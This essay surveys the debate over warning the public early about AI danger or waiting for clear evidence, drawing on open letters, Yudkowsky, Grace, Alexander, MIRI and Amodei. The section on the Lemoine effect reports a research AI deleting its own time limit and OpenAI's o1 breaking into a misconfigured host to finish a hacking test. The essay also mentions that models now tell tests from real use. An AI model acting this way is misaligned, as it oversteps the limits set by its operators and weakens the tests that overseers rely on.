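# Whether to warn early or wait for stronger evidence of AI danger

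## The choice between warning early and waiting

People who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to become dangerous disagree about when to tell the public. Some warn early, before there is clear evidence that the danger is present. Others wait for clear evidence, meaning evidence that persuades informed skeptics, such as an incident or a test that anyone can repeat. This disagreement exists within research groups, governments and frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable AI models), often between people who agree about how large the danger is.

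A researcher who tests AI systems might come to believe that there is about a one-in-ten chance of their causing grave harm within three years. The evidence is a trend in test results, some odd behaviour in experiments, and an argument about where current training methods lead, none of which would convince a sceptical colleague. Publishing now would give institutions up to three years to prepare protective measures. But by the researcher's own estimate, there is a nine-in-ten chance that the harm won't occur in that time, and then fewer people may listen to the next warning. Waiting for better evidence would make the eventual warning easier to believe, but might leave only six months to act on it.

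### Two ways to be wrong

A researcher can err by warning of a harm that does not come or by staying silent about one that does. For a given body of evidence, guarding against either error makes the other more likely. Every researcher has some threshold of probability below which they stay silent. Suppose ten unrelated dangers come up over a career, each with a one-in-ten chance of being real. A researcher with a 5 per cent threshold warns about all ten and should expect nine false alarms and no missed harms. One with a 50 per cent threshold raises no false alarms but should expect to miss one real harm. Changing the threshold cannot remove both errors, because the researcher cannot tell the ten cases apart. Better evidence would distinguish them, but gathering it leaves less time to act before any harm occurs.

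It is also easier to blame someone for a false warning than for staying silent. A false warning can be traced to a person and a date, but silence usually goes unnoticed, and if the harm does come, everyone who kept quiet shares the blame. This gives cautious people a private reason to wait that has little to do with the public interest. Other people have a private reason to speak, because alarm attracts attention.

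A warning can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a warning of a danger that never comes. A premature warning is a warning of a danger that may be real but does not come within the period the audience expected. If a researcher warns of harm within three years and none is visible when the fourth begins, nobody can yet tell which of the two has happened. People may also have heeded the warning and prevented the harm, which looks much the same from outside. The distinction affects what to believe next, because a false alarm means the reasoning about the danger was wrong, while a premature warning may mean only that the reasoning about its timing was wrong.

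Much depends on what the audience understood. The researcher said one in ten, but a headline writer may have dropped the odds. If the researcher's estimate was sound, there was a 90% chance of three quiet years, compared with 100% if there was no danger. Three quiet years are therefore only weak evidence against the estimate, but strong evidence against a headline that presented the danger as certain.

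People who warn about AI can avoid being proved wrong about timing by giving no date. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and that less than a decade later Norbert Wiener, another mathematician, warned that people would be unable to stop machines pursuing their own objectives. But officials can't tell from an undated prediction whether to prepare this year or in fifty years.

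### Warnings and demands

A warning that something may happen differs from a demand to stop now, and two documents from the spring of 2023 show how large the difference can be. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), known as the pause letter, called on AI companies to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. If the companies would not do so quickly, it called on governments to impose a moratorium. Two months later, the extinction statement, given in full in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), said in a single sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This was a request, but it named no specific action that anyone could refuse to take. According to its preamble,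 quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the statement was meant to "open up discussion" of risks that people find hard to raise.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement, and their companies kept training stronger models. That position is at least coherent, though critics may call it hypocrisy, because a person can think the danger is real and also think that a halt would fail or that less careful rivals would ignore it. The pause letter warned of propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control, so a reader could also support the pause without believing that AI might kill everyone.

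A warning and a demand for action need different support. A warning that the chance of disaster is one in ten is sound if that estimate is about right. A demand also requires showing that the proposed measure would work and that its downsides would be smaller than the harm it prevents. Refuting the demand therefore does not refute the warning, although an audience that hears both together may reject both.

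Demands also vary in who has to produce the evidence. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute dates to September 2025, signatories called for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. Under that rule, the ban would stay in place while evidence of safety is lacking. The AI company employees behind the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" asked for much less. They wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

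### Who warns, and whom

Independent researchers, company heads, employees and official panels have all issued warnings, but they do not see the same evidence. Developers know which safety problems came up in training and how a model did on internal tests, and much of this stays inside the company. They also have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that over 100 experts helped to prepare, describes this imbalance. Executives and employees will therefore often see a danger first. But they also have a stake in the product, so listeners may suspect them of marketing when they raise alarms and of self-interest when they offer reassurance. A warning from an executive who has long argued for speed is harder to discount on those grounds. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum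 grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" after a security incident at the company.

Official panels are more independent but slower. The *International AI Safety Report* came out in February 2026 and drew on evidence published before December 2025. It makes no policy recommendations, so it warns without calling for action. The United Nations (UN) also separated these roles when its own scientific panel reported in July 2026. The panel assessed the evidence without prescribing policy, and the Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for action. He told governments "do not wait", according to UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026).

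Open letters about AI danger address the public and, through the public, legislators, while panel reports go to governments. Details that would be dangerous to print, such as how a model might help someone make a pathogen, are better suited to a private warning, which is given to responsible people, such as security officials, without publication. An official with the right powers can order a test of the claim, whereas a newspaper reader mostly has to decide whether to trust the person making it.

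### The evidence dilemma and the Collingridge dilemma

A legislator who hears an early warning faces a problem similar to the researcher's, one that Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI systems change quickly and evidence about their risks comes slowly, so a policymaker who acts early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm.

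The delay is due partly to secrecy and partly to the state of the science. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will do, and tests before release are a poor guide to how it will behave afterwards. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is safe.

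The evidence on AI dangers is uneven. There are good data on harms from AI-generated media and on AI's ability to find weaknesses in software. For dangers that depend on future abilities, researchers have to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory, and the timing of a warning matters most for these dangers. Several developers acted without proof in 2025, when they added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

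Evidence of danger does not guarantee that companies will act on it. Those that spend time on safety can lose ground to rivals that do not, and many of the harms fall on outsiders. Bengio and colleagues point out that these pressures persist even when the evidence is available.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in 1980, in a passage quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018). Early in a technology's life, when society could still control it, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". A young technology is still changing, and its effects show only after people have built it into products, deployed it widely and embedded it in social and economic life, according to the law review article *Social Control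 of Technological Risks*. By then firms and customers depend on it. The problem is especially acute for AI because a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot recall them.

The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma concern different drawbacks of waiting. Collingridge was concerned with how difficult and expensive it is to change a technology once it is established. Bengio and colleagues stress the harm that people may suffer in the meantime, which could be sudden and could come before anyone depends on the system that causes it.

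Collingridge proposed ways to control technology despite the dilemma, including keeping several technical options open, preferring decisions that people can later correct, and managing how deeply a technology becomes entrenched. These remedies all make mistakes less harmful, which also lowers the stakes in choosing when to warn. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers readily cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of Collingridge's argument, including the remedies.

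The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which reached member states in July, describes this problem. The General Assembly established the 40-member panel in 2025. The panel writes that policymakers need evidence to make consequential decisions, but "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late". It cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, if a study takes a year from first test to publication, the leading systems at publication can handle tasks roughly three to eight times as long as the tested systems could.

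The United Nations press release (2026) uses slightly different wording, in which the trouble comes by the time the evidence "is clear". The difference matters because some evidence of dangerous behaviour already exists, and much of the dispute over early warnings is about whether to speak before it becomes clear. Both UN versions stress the risk of waiting but leave out the risk of bad early rules, which Bengio and colleagues discuss alongside it. The agreement between the two expert bodies is also less independent than it looks, since Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who signed the extinction statement, chairs one and co-chairs the other. Still, the UN text represents a broad consensus among members from every region, and its warning is fairly restrained. The Next Web's *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules* describes the text's main subject as the difference in pace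 between AI and the institutions around it, more than any single catastrophe.

### Public warnings and events, 2019 to 2026

Six episodes since 2019 show the choice in practice:

- 14 February 2019: OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating model, over fears of misuse, as it explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019).
- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter.
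- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it believed could reshape cybersecurity, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company did not plan a general release.
- 28 July 2026: Employees of frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier", with 1,134 signatures on the first day according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026).
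- September 2026: Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down, days after two former Anthropic safety researchers voiced their fears in public, as ABC News reported.

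## The case for warning before the evidence is clear

Waiting for clear evidence is sensible if the evidence will arrive, people will recognise it, and enough time will remain to act. People who favour early warnings doubt that all three conditions will hold for AI. Some add that anyone who believes the public is in danger ought to tell the public, however weak the evidence.

### No fire alarm for AI

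The best-known argument against waiting is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can. The essay starts from an experiment that psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire, then let white smoke into the room through a vent and watched.

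Of the students who sat alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke. If students in groups of three had each acted independently and reported it at the same rate, at least one would have done so in over 98 per cent of groups. In Latané and Darley's experiment, someone reported it in only three of the eight groups. Only one of the 24 students in those groups did so in the first four minutes, according to a passage from their paper that a reader quotes in the forum discussion of *Beyond fire alarms*. When a student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, the reporting rate fell to 10 per cent.

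Yudkowsky attributes this to people not wanting to look panicky. Each person keeps a calm face while checking the others, sees only calm faces, and stays put. People do leave when a fire alarm rings, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door, because in Yudkowsky's experience there is hardly ever a fire when an alarm rings. They leave because everyone knows that the others hear the alarm too, so nobody loses face by walking out.

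Yudkowsky expects many warning signs from AI, but he predicts that none short of a working AGI will convince everyone, let alone convince everyone that everyone else is convinced. People will be able to dispute each new result by saying that the task was easier than it looked, and often they will be right. For example, when the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, the main lesson was that a machine could play chess without much general intelligence.

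Even inventors have misjudged how close they were. By Yudkowsky's account, Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and the brothers flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. A technology arrives when the best-informed team can build it, so an average expert's feeling that the problem is still very hard is poor evidence of when it will arrive.

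Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent AI researchers, most of whom thought AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing that AI would certainly not do within two years. After a silence, panellists gave two tentative answers. One was that programs would not reach 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, on which they then scored 50 to 60 per cent. Within months, researchers made a large and unexpected advance on the test, though their programs did not reach 80 per cent. Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that the panel's confidence about the distant future did not rest on a detailed model of progress. He thought the same of most confident claims that AGI was near.

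On this view, people who wait for clear signs before acting will wait until it is too late. Yudkowsky suggests that people check their motives by imagining that everyone on Earth agreed AGI had an even chance of arriving within a certain number of years, and that everyone approved of some precaution. If taking the precaution feels much easier in the imagined case, the hesitation was about other people's opinions, since the odds are the same in both cases.

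The essay urges people to begin research on AI safety, which they can do without alarming anyone. Extending its argument to public warnings takes a further step. If no event will ever make alarm respectable, someone has to express it while it is still embarrassing, and the argument assumes that doing so makes it easier for the next person.

### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021), who has surveyed machine learning researchers about AI risk, agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but thinks it is wrong about fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the 1968 experiment, participants who sat among actors stayed in their seats even though a smoke alarm was ringing. When a Woolworths store in Manchester caught fire in 1979, ten people died, all in the restaurant, where some customers reportedly wanted to finish their meals although they could hear the alarm. Grace suspects alarms mostly help by waking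 people who are asleep. In schools and dormitories, they also work because someone in authority will make trouble for anyone who stays.

In Grace's experience, groups usually respond to danger gradually. One person asks whether anyone can smell something, another says yes, and a third gets up to look. She thinks societies respond in much the same way. Worry about recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, began with a few scientists and grew despite opposition until researchers met at the Asilomar conference. The closest thing to an alarm about the ozone layer was a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, and Grace presumes that smaller groups were already worried and investigating by then. On this account, people can decide how much concern to express as the evidence builds, rather than having to choose between acting now and waiting forever. Grace advises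 against taking drastic action just because there will never be a clear alarm.

The disagreement is partly about why the students stayed in their seats. Latané and Darley favoured the view that other people's calm made the smoke seem harmless. Students who had not reported it said they had taken it for steam or smog, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Grace also points to an earlier experiment in which participants overheard someone having a seizure in another room. Those who thought they were the only listener reacted, on average, in less than a third of the time taken by those who thought others could hear it too, even though no one could see how they responded. Embarrassment does not explain that result well. Better evidence should help people who misread the danger, whereas embarrassed people need someone else to go first. Saying aloud that the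 room is filling with smoke helps in both cases, so the argument for speaking early holds up better than Yudkowsky's account of alarms.

The smoke in the experiment was also harmless, and people may behave differently in real danger. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis, which pools earlier experiments, in which the presence of others did not make people less likely to intervene in violent or dangerous emergencies and could even make them more likely to. *Bystanders’ Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* describes a more modest finding, that the presence of others matters less when people see the situation as dangerous. But a disputed danger from future AI is more like the smoke in the experiment than an attack in the street, because everyone watching an attack can see the danger.

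One reader of *Beyond fire alarms* objected that Grace had shown that alarms are rare, but not that people cope well without them. The reader cited COVID-19, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Chernobyl reactor accident. Both sides picked their own cases, so their examples don't show how often gradual concern grows fast enough. Grace suspects that concern about AI will come too late.

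Events since 2017 partly support both writers. The list of signatories to the extinction statement shows that alarm gradually became respectable before anyone had built a system that people agreed was AGI, as Grace's account would suggest. But people still disagree about whether it is time to act, as Yudkowsky predicted.

Grace adds that people design and install fire alarms, and could design similar alarms for AI. They could choose measurable tests in advance, agree on the precautions each result would require, and get respected institutions to endorse the scheme. Nobody would then have to look frightened, because people with no reason to feel embarrassed would already have made the decision.

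### The Lemoine effect

Some people who accept that there may never be a universal alarm still hope for a warning shot, a real incident that does limited harm and shows that worse is possible. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, doubt that it would have much effect. In *The Lemoine Effect*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to their book on the danger of superhuman AI, they describe a pattern named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who drew ridicule for claiming that the company's AI system LaMDA was sentient.

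The pattern begins when the most easily alarmed person gives a warning, which is necessarily too early. Other people correctly reject it because the technology does not yet justify it. But they also learn to see such warnings as foolish, and keep rejecting them as the technology improves. The argument depends on the assumptions that dangerous behaviour appears gradually, so the first cases are weak, and that people judge later cases by their resemblance to the first.

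Yudkowsky and Soares use claims of consciousness as their main example. In decades of science fiction, decent people took notice when a machine said it had feelings. When chatbots trained on human writing began saying so, developers instructed them to treat the question as open. Yudkowsky and Soares think those systems probably weren't conscious, but they worry that companies and governments got used to ignoring the claim when it meant little and may keep ignoring it if it comes to mean more.

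*Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, a 2024 Astral Codex Ten post by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, describes two examples of alarming behaviour by AI systems. The Japanese startup Sakana had built a system to do computer science research autonomously, and when an experiment ran over its time limit, the system edited its code to remove the limit. A programmer who looked into it found a mundane explanation. The software had shown a language model an error message and asked for a fix, and deleting the limit was an obvious one. OpenAI's o1 model did something more impressive in a hacking test. The testers had mistakenly made the target file inaccessible, so the model got into a misconfigured part of the host computer and created a new test environment that contained the file. OpenAI called this benign but said it reflected elements of power seeking.

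Alexander recalls that in 2010 people would have called both kinds of behaviour signs of a dangerous AI, but hardly anyone was frightened once real systems showed them. He expects this to continue, to the point where "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it".

*What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, on the website of the writer Gwern Branwen, argues that people would call an AI incident a disaster if it did serious harm, but can otherwise call it a minor bug each time, patch it and carry on. Whether an event counts as a warning shot is therefore a matter of judgment, and people who doubted the danger beforehand can decide that it doesn't. Similarly, before plane crashes and factory explosions, staff see small faults that have no consequences, conclude that such faults don't matter, and push on until several of them happen at once.

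Alexander concedes that he can't call the dismissals wrong, since each incident did have an innocent explanation and nobody should live in fear of a model that invents journal references. People may also have become less concerned because they learned that the signs they had chosen were poor ones. Alexander replies that the advances look different when taken together. Each one alone seems like a mere trick, but someone who finds a new excuse for every one in a long series starts to look as if they are changing the standard each time. People can guard against this by writing down in advance what would change their minds, although Alexander observes that hardly anyone now dares to propose such a test.

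The Lemoine effect can also be used to argue for keeping quiet. If early alarms teach people to ignore later ones, every early warning does some of that damage. A defender of early warning can reply that the most easily alarmed people will speak anyway, and that if careful people stay silent, they leave the subject to them. A careful warning can also say that today's system is harmless and that the trend is the concern, so listeners have less reason to dismiss the warning when that system does no harm. But this works only if audiences remember the qualification. The Lemoine effect therefore weakens the case for waiting, because it makes later evidence less persuasive than it should be, but it does less to show that speaking early is wise.

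### When the danger has not come yet

In Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander argues against dismissing a warning because earlier ones came to nothing. In his example, a doctor tells a patient not to take 100 milligrams of an experimental drug because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor then advises against going any higher, but the patient takes 250 milligrams, then 500, with no ill effects. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams, and dies. The doctor had said only that 100 milligrams might kill, and surviving one dose did not show that a higher one was safe.

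The earlier point about the researcher's three quiet years extends to other odds and longer stretches of time. Suppose one person says that a disaster has probability *p* in each period, another says the probability is zero, and a listener starts out thinking them equally likely to be right. The chance of *n* quiet periods in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if the first person is right and 1 if the second is. After *n* quiet periods, the listener's belief in the first person should fall from a half to (1 − *p*)ⁿ / (1 + (1 − *p*)ⁿ).

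| Chance of disaster claimed per period | Belief in the claim after 3 quiet periods | After 10 quiet periods |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48.5% | 45% |
| 10% | 42% | 26% |
| 90% | 0.1% | practically zero |

Alexander works through the 2 per cent case for three periods, using the example of whether new Western weapons for Ukraine would provoke Russia into using a nuclear weapon. If the danger grows over time, a quiet early period is even weaker evidence against it than it appears from the table, because even the worried person expected little to happen at first.

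Alexander admits he made this mistake himself. Critics said in 2020 and 2022 that Joe Biden had dementia, but Biden then performed well in public, so Alexander ignored them when they said it again in 2024. But Alexander puts the chance of a man of that age developing dementia at about 4 per cent a year, so two more years had added about 8 percentage points to the risk, whatever the critics' motives and however wrong they had been before.

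Alexander sees the same error in the debate over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing for AI models somewhat larger than any that then existed. Opponents said that safety advocates had already worried about models a hundredth and a tenth of that size, and that all of those had proved harmless. He answers that AI will presumably be able to do serious damage at some level of ability, but nobody knows which level, so it is worth checking each time even though the first several checks will probably find nothing.

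People are right to stop listening to some repeated warnings. Alexander imagines a woman called Penny Panic who announces before every election that the Republicans will abolish democracy if they win. They win several times without doing so. Another election doesn't make that outcome more likely than it was at the last one, so she can't justify repeating the warning by pointing to a growing risk. A listener who thought there was almost no chance, and who moved to 45 per cent after giving weight to Penny's estimate of 90, should drop to 0.09 per cent after three ordinary terms.

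Much therefore depends on whether AI is more like the drug or the elections. Alexander's premise is hard to dispute, since it would be surprising if AI in the year 2500 still could not break into important computer systems or help terrorists. But a sceptic can accept this premise about what AI will be able to do and still deny that humans will lose control of it, because defences and methods of control may improve along with the systems. The risk of losing control may therefore not rise steadily towards certainty, and a long period without trouble would be stronger evidence against it.

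The drug story also leaves out the symptoms a patient might have before reaching a fatal dose. If a lethal drug usually causes nausea at half the lethal amount, a patient who feels well at 500 milligrams has reason to think the lethal dose is well above that. Years without trouble are likewise more reassuring if a dangerous AI would first cause smaller troubles, and less reassuring if the danger would come suddenly or if people would explain the smaller troubles away. Alexander's argument works best as a defence of warnings that state modest odds and ask for a small step, such as a test. It is a much weaker defence of a person who was nearly certain and named a date.

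### Candour

Another argument for warning early concerns honesty rather than the effects of warning. People who study a danger know things that the public can't easily find out, and the public bears the risk. If experts believe the danger is grave but say something milder because people will accept it more readily, they are deciding for the public how much it should know. They also risk being found out, which would give people reason to doubt their reassurances as well as their warnings.

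Many of the investors, politicians and AI safety advocates Leahy and Gabe spoke to thought it would be best if progress towards AGI stopped, but considered a halt infeasible. They therefore argued in public for smaller measures they thought achievable, fearing that people would stop listening if they took a more extreme position. They meant well and avoided outright lies, but Leahy and Gabe object that they were still hiding what they believed.

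MIRI's 2024 communications strategy aims to persuade the major powers to shut down worldwide development of the most capable AI, because MIRI expects smarter-than-human AI to destroy humanity otherwise. Advisers had told its staff to be more diplomatic and to build up credibility rather than risk it by seeming strange. MIRI declined, partly because many other organisations already take that approach, and many people in them agree with MIRI in private but express milder views in public. It also thinks that audiences can tell when they are being manipulated, and that a mild message will never persuade governments to take drastic measures.

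MIRI accepts that bluntness may lead people to discount its views or stop inviting it in the short term, but expects its reputation for straight talking to outlast those effects. It also doesn't think it can put the question off until there is better evidence. Demonstrations, which deliberately test or display a dangerous ability in an existing system, can show early forms of the abilities that worry MIRI. But MIRI believes that by the time anyone can demonstrate the worst of them, "it will be too late".

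In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argues that the manner of speaking matters too. He says listeners pick up on a speaker's shame, and take the danger more seriously from someone who treats it as a plain and sensible concern than from someone who seems embarrassed to raise it. This fits Yudkowsky's reading of the smoke experiment, in which people take cues from each other's faces. But a speaker who treats a conclusion as obvious when the audience finds it strange may seem not to have understood their doubts.

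Most of MIRI's stated reasons are predictions about what will work, and it says it finds the effects of its interviews and articles hard to measure. Its point about other organisations is a reason for some in the debate to speak bluntly, but not for everyone to do so, because the gap MIRI wants to fill would close if others followed its example.

An honest belief can also be poorly founded. One reader of *MIRI 2024 communications strategy* complained that Yudkowsky has no good record of predicting the course of AI and makes claims that nobody can check in advance. Yudkowsky argues in his defence that the end of a process can be easier to predict than the steps along the way. Another reader supported him by pointing out that scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 but not the weather in two months. The comparison supports his argument only partly, because climate scientists can test their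 models against long records of past temperatures, and no such record exists for superintelligence.

A duty of candour does not remove this problem, but it requires speakers to report their doubts along with their fears. A researcher who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of disaster must also tell the public that there is a nine-in-ten chance of avoiding it, and someone who thinks the danger is small must say so too. Candour also allows silence. People who decline to discuss a half-finished test result deceive nobody, provided they don't offer reassurance they don't believe.

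## The case for holding public alarm until the evidence is strong

A person can believe that AI may cause a catastrophe and still think it is too soon to alarm the public. People with this view usually support research, testing and modest rules in the meantime. They object to telling the public that disaster is coming, or demanding drastic measures, before there is evidence that would persuade a sceptic.

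The case for waiting rests on four claims. If a warning seems to have been wrong, people will take the next one less seriously. Alarm without evidence turns the danger into a partisan issue. Lawmakers who write rules before they know what form a danger will take will fail to address it. Time gained too early is of little use, because researchers don't yet have the systems they need to study.

### What early alarm can cost

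An official who backs a false alarm is embarrassed and will want more proof next time. Outsiders seldom distinguish one group of worried experts from another, so cautious researchers who kept quiet also lose credibility when their bolder colleagues raise a false alarm.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes the complaint about partisanship in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He wrote that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent. He thought they sounded like religion or science fiction and called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He considered a backlash inevitable and expected the issue to become "culturally polarized and therefore gridlocked". By 2025 many politicians cared more about AI's opportunities than its risks, although he believed real danger was considerably closer than in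 2023. Once voters treat an issue as a test of loyalty, a legislator who changes sides loses support, regardless of the latest experimental results.

Anthropic's own safety policy gave Amodei a reason to distrust early rules. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that when a company fixes a rigid list of requirements for future models, the ones that matter very little are likely to take up 95 per cent of the effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. The percentage seems to be an illustration rather than a measurement. Rewriting a law is much harder than rewriting a company's policy, which the company can do within months.

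A third essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), also makes the argument about time. He says that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody could say what they would do with it. The models of that year could not act coherently on their own or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Trying to make them safe felt to him like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026 researchers could watch models misbehave in ways that resembled the behaviour they feared, so he thought an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Pausing too early may also make a later pause harder to get, if people conclude that the first achieved nothing.

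The philosopher Nick Bostrom comes to a similar conclusion about when to slow down. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without some great medical advance. In many versions of his model, developers should move quickly until they have the capability and then pause briefly before putting it to full use. The abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) reprints, calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The model counts only the interests of people who already exist. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a longer delay, because they have far more to lose from a catastrophe and less from waiting.

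Amodei's argument about time is strongest for laboratory research. Training officials, setting up testing bodies and negotiating with other countries don't require a dangerous model, and all of this work could have started in 2023. The amount of time needed is also disputed. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), speaking for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, says it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. If so, developers who wait to slow down until models become good subjects for study may start too late.

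The points about rules and time are arguments against demanding action, not against warning the public. Someone who accepted both could still have told the public in 2023 that the danger was real and asked only for research money and better measurement. They would also have to accept the points about credibility and partisanship to conclude that the warning itself should wait.

People who favour waiting also have to expect stronger evidence to arrive. In an interview that Wiblin summarises, the philosopher Toby Ord thinks people who doubt that governments will ever agree to restrain AI are assuming the danger will stay abstract and controversial. In his view, if progress is gradual, increasingly capable systems will make the threat visible, and governments may then accept restrictions they now reject. In his essay on fire alarms, Yudkowsky instead predicts that people will explain away each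 new sign.

### The embarrassment of 2028

In June 2023, shortly after the extinction statement, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, wrote that he worried the campaign had been "too successful too soon". Famous scientists, company heads and political leaders had all begun to take the danger seriously.

The press was giving people the impression that disaster was close. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that AI able to threaten human survival was most likely more than ten years away, and perhaps 20 or 30, though he admitted that he had no rigorous model for this estimate. In his scenario for 2028, nothing on the scale of extinction has happened. People have enjoyed AI's benefits and suffered its everyday harms, perhaps in somewhat worse forms than in 2023. The public remembers the scare as it remembers *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report that many people regard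 as a failed prophecy of collapse. But the period of greatest risk is just beginning, and leaders need to act together. They are harder to persuade because they remember how foolish the earlier alarm made everyone look.

Ó hÉigeartaigh did not think the campaign had been a mistake. He thought the research and agreements required might take several decades, and that this early support might prove necessary. His advice was mostly about wording. He wanted campaigners to say that nobody knows when dangerous AI will come and that it may well take more than a decade, but that the work has to start anyway because the danger could come sooner and because choices made now will have lasting effects.

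He also told campaigners not to gloat, since they might lose the public debate again within five years, and not to assume that most AI researchers agreed with them. He advised them to avoid quarrels with researchers who study AI's present harms, because those researchers might well appear to have been right, and the two groups already wanted some of the same things, such as outside testing and licensing. He also advised planning for the embarrassment of politicians who had spoken up. This advice supports warning the public without giving a date more than it supports staying silent.

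One reader replied that even if transformative AI were 20 or 30 years away, AI would still be doing impressive things in 2033, and few people would accuse the campaigners of 2023 of crying wolf. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counter-argument. A second reader was more confident still, and expected personal assistants and automation to keep people taking the subject seriously even if research stagnated. A third disagreed with both, arguing that people would be using helpful products that seemed harmless, and would take this as proof that the warnings had been wrong. Visible harms might not help either, because anger about lost jobs or misinformation could produce rules that did nothing about the larger danger.

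Ó hÉigeartaigh's ten years would end in mid-2033, and some prominent forecasts fall well before then. In January 2026 Amodei thought that AI more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields could be one or two years away, and that there was a very strong chance it would come within the next few. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is more worried about AI than Amodei is, put the chance of its arriving by the end of 2027 at less than 10 per cent. Neither forecast rules out a long wait. But if Amodei is right, the warnings of 2023 came perhaps four to six years early, and the long quiet period that Ó hÉigeartaigh feared will not happen.

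Part of the scenario happened earlier than expected. According to Amodei, politicians had turned from AI's risks to its opportunities by 2025, two years after the extinction statement. Politicians can evidently shift their attention well before a forecast has had time to fail.

### GPT-2 and its lessons

OpenAI had already issued an early warning on a smaller scale. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2 but published only a much smaller version, describing this as "an experiment in responsible disclosure" (quoted in AbuAssar, *OpenAI's GPT-2*). According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the company changed course in May and began releasing progressively larger versions. By November, when it published the full model, the feared harms had not appeared and other developers had built alternatives. Researchers had disagreed about whether the delay was a wise precaution or a publicity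 stunt.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told the US Congress in June 2019 that the staged release of GPT-2 was a prototype for responsible behaviour. Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, reconsidered the episode in June 2024 in "GPT2, Five Years On", an essay in issue 375 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. OpenAI had predicted that people would use such systems for misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse, spam and phishing. Clark wrote that all of these had happened, but mostly with far better systems that came years later, and that they had so far mattered less than OpenAI expected. In his view, the most disruptive use was one OpenAI had not listed, which was generating large amounts of low-grade text because websites could make money from it.

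The warning about GPT-2 was therefore mainly premature rather than false. Clark thinks people who understand a technology may foresee what it will do, but have a poor record of predicting the timing, scale and severity. He compares the problem to a traders' saying that the market can stay irrational longer than a trader can stay solvent. He attributes part of the error to OpenAI having asked what an evil OpenAI might do with the model. Few groups in the world had that much skill and money, and misuse became common only once simple tools such as ChatGPT let anyone try it.

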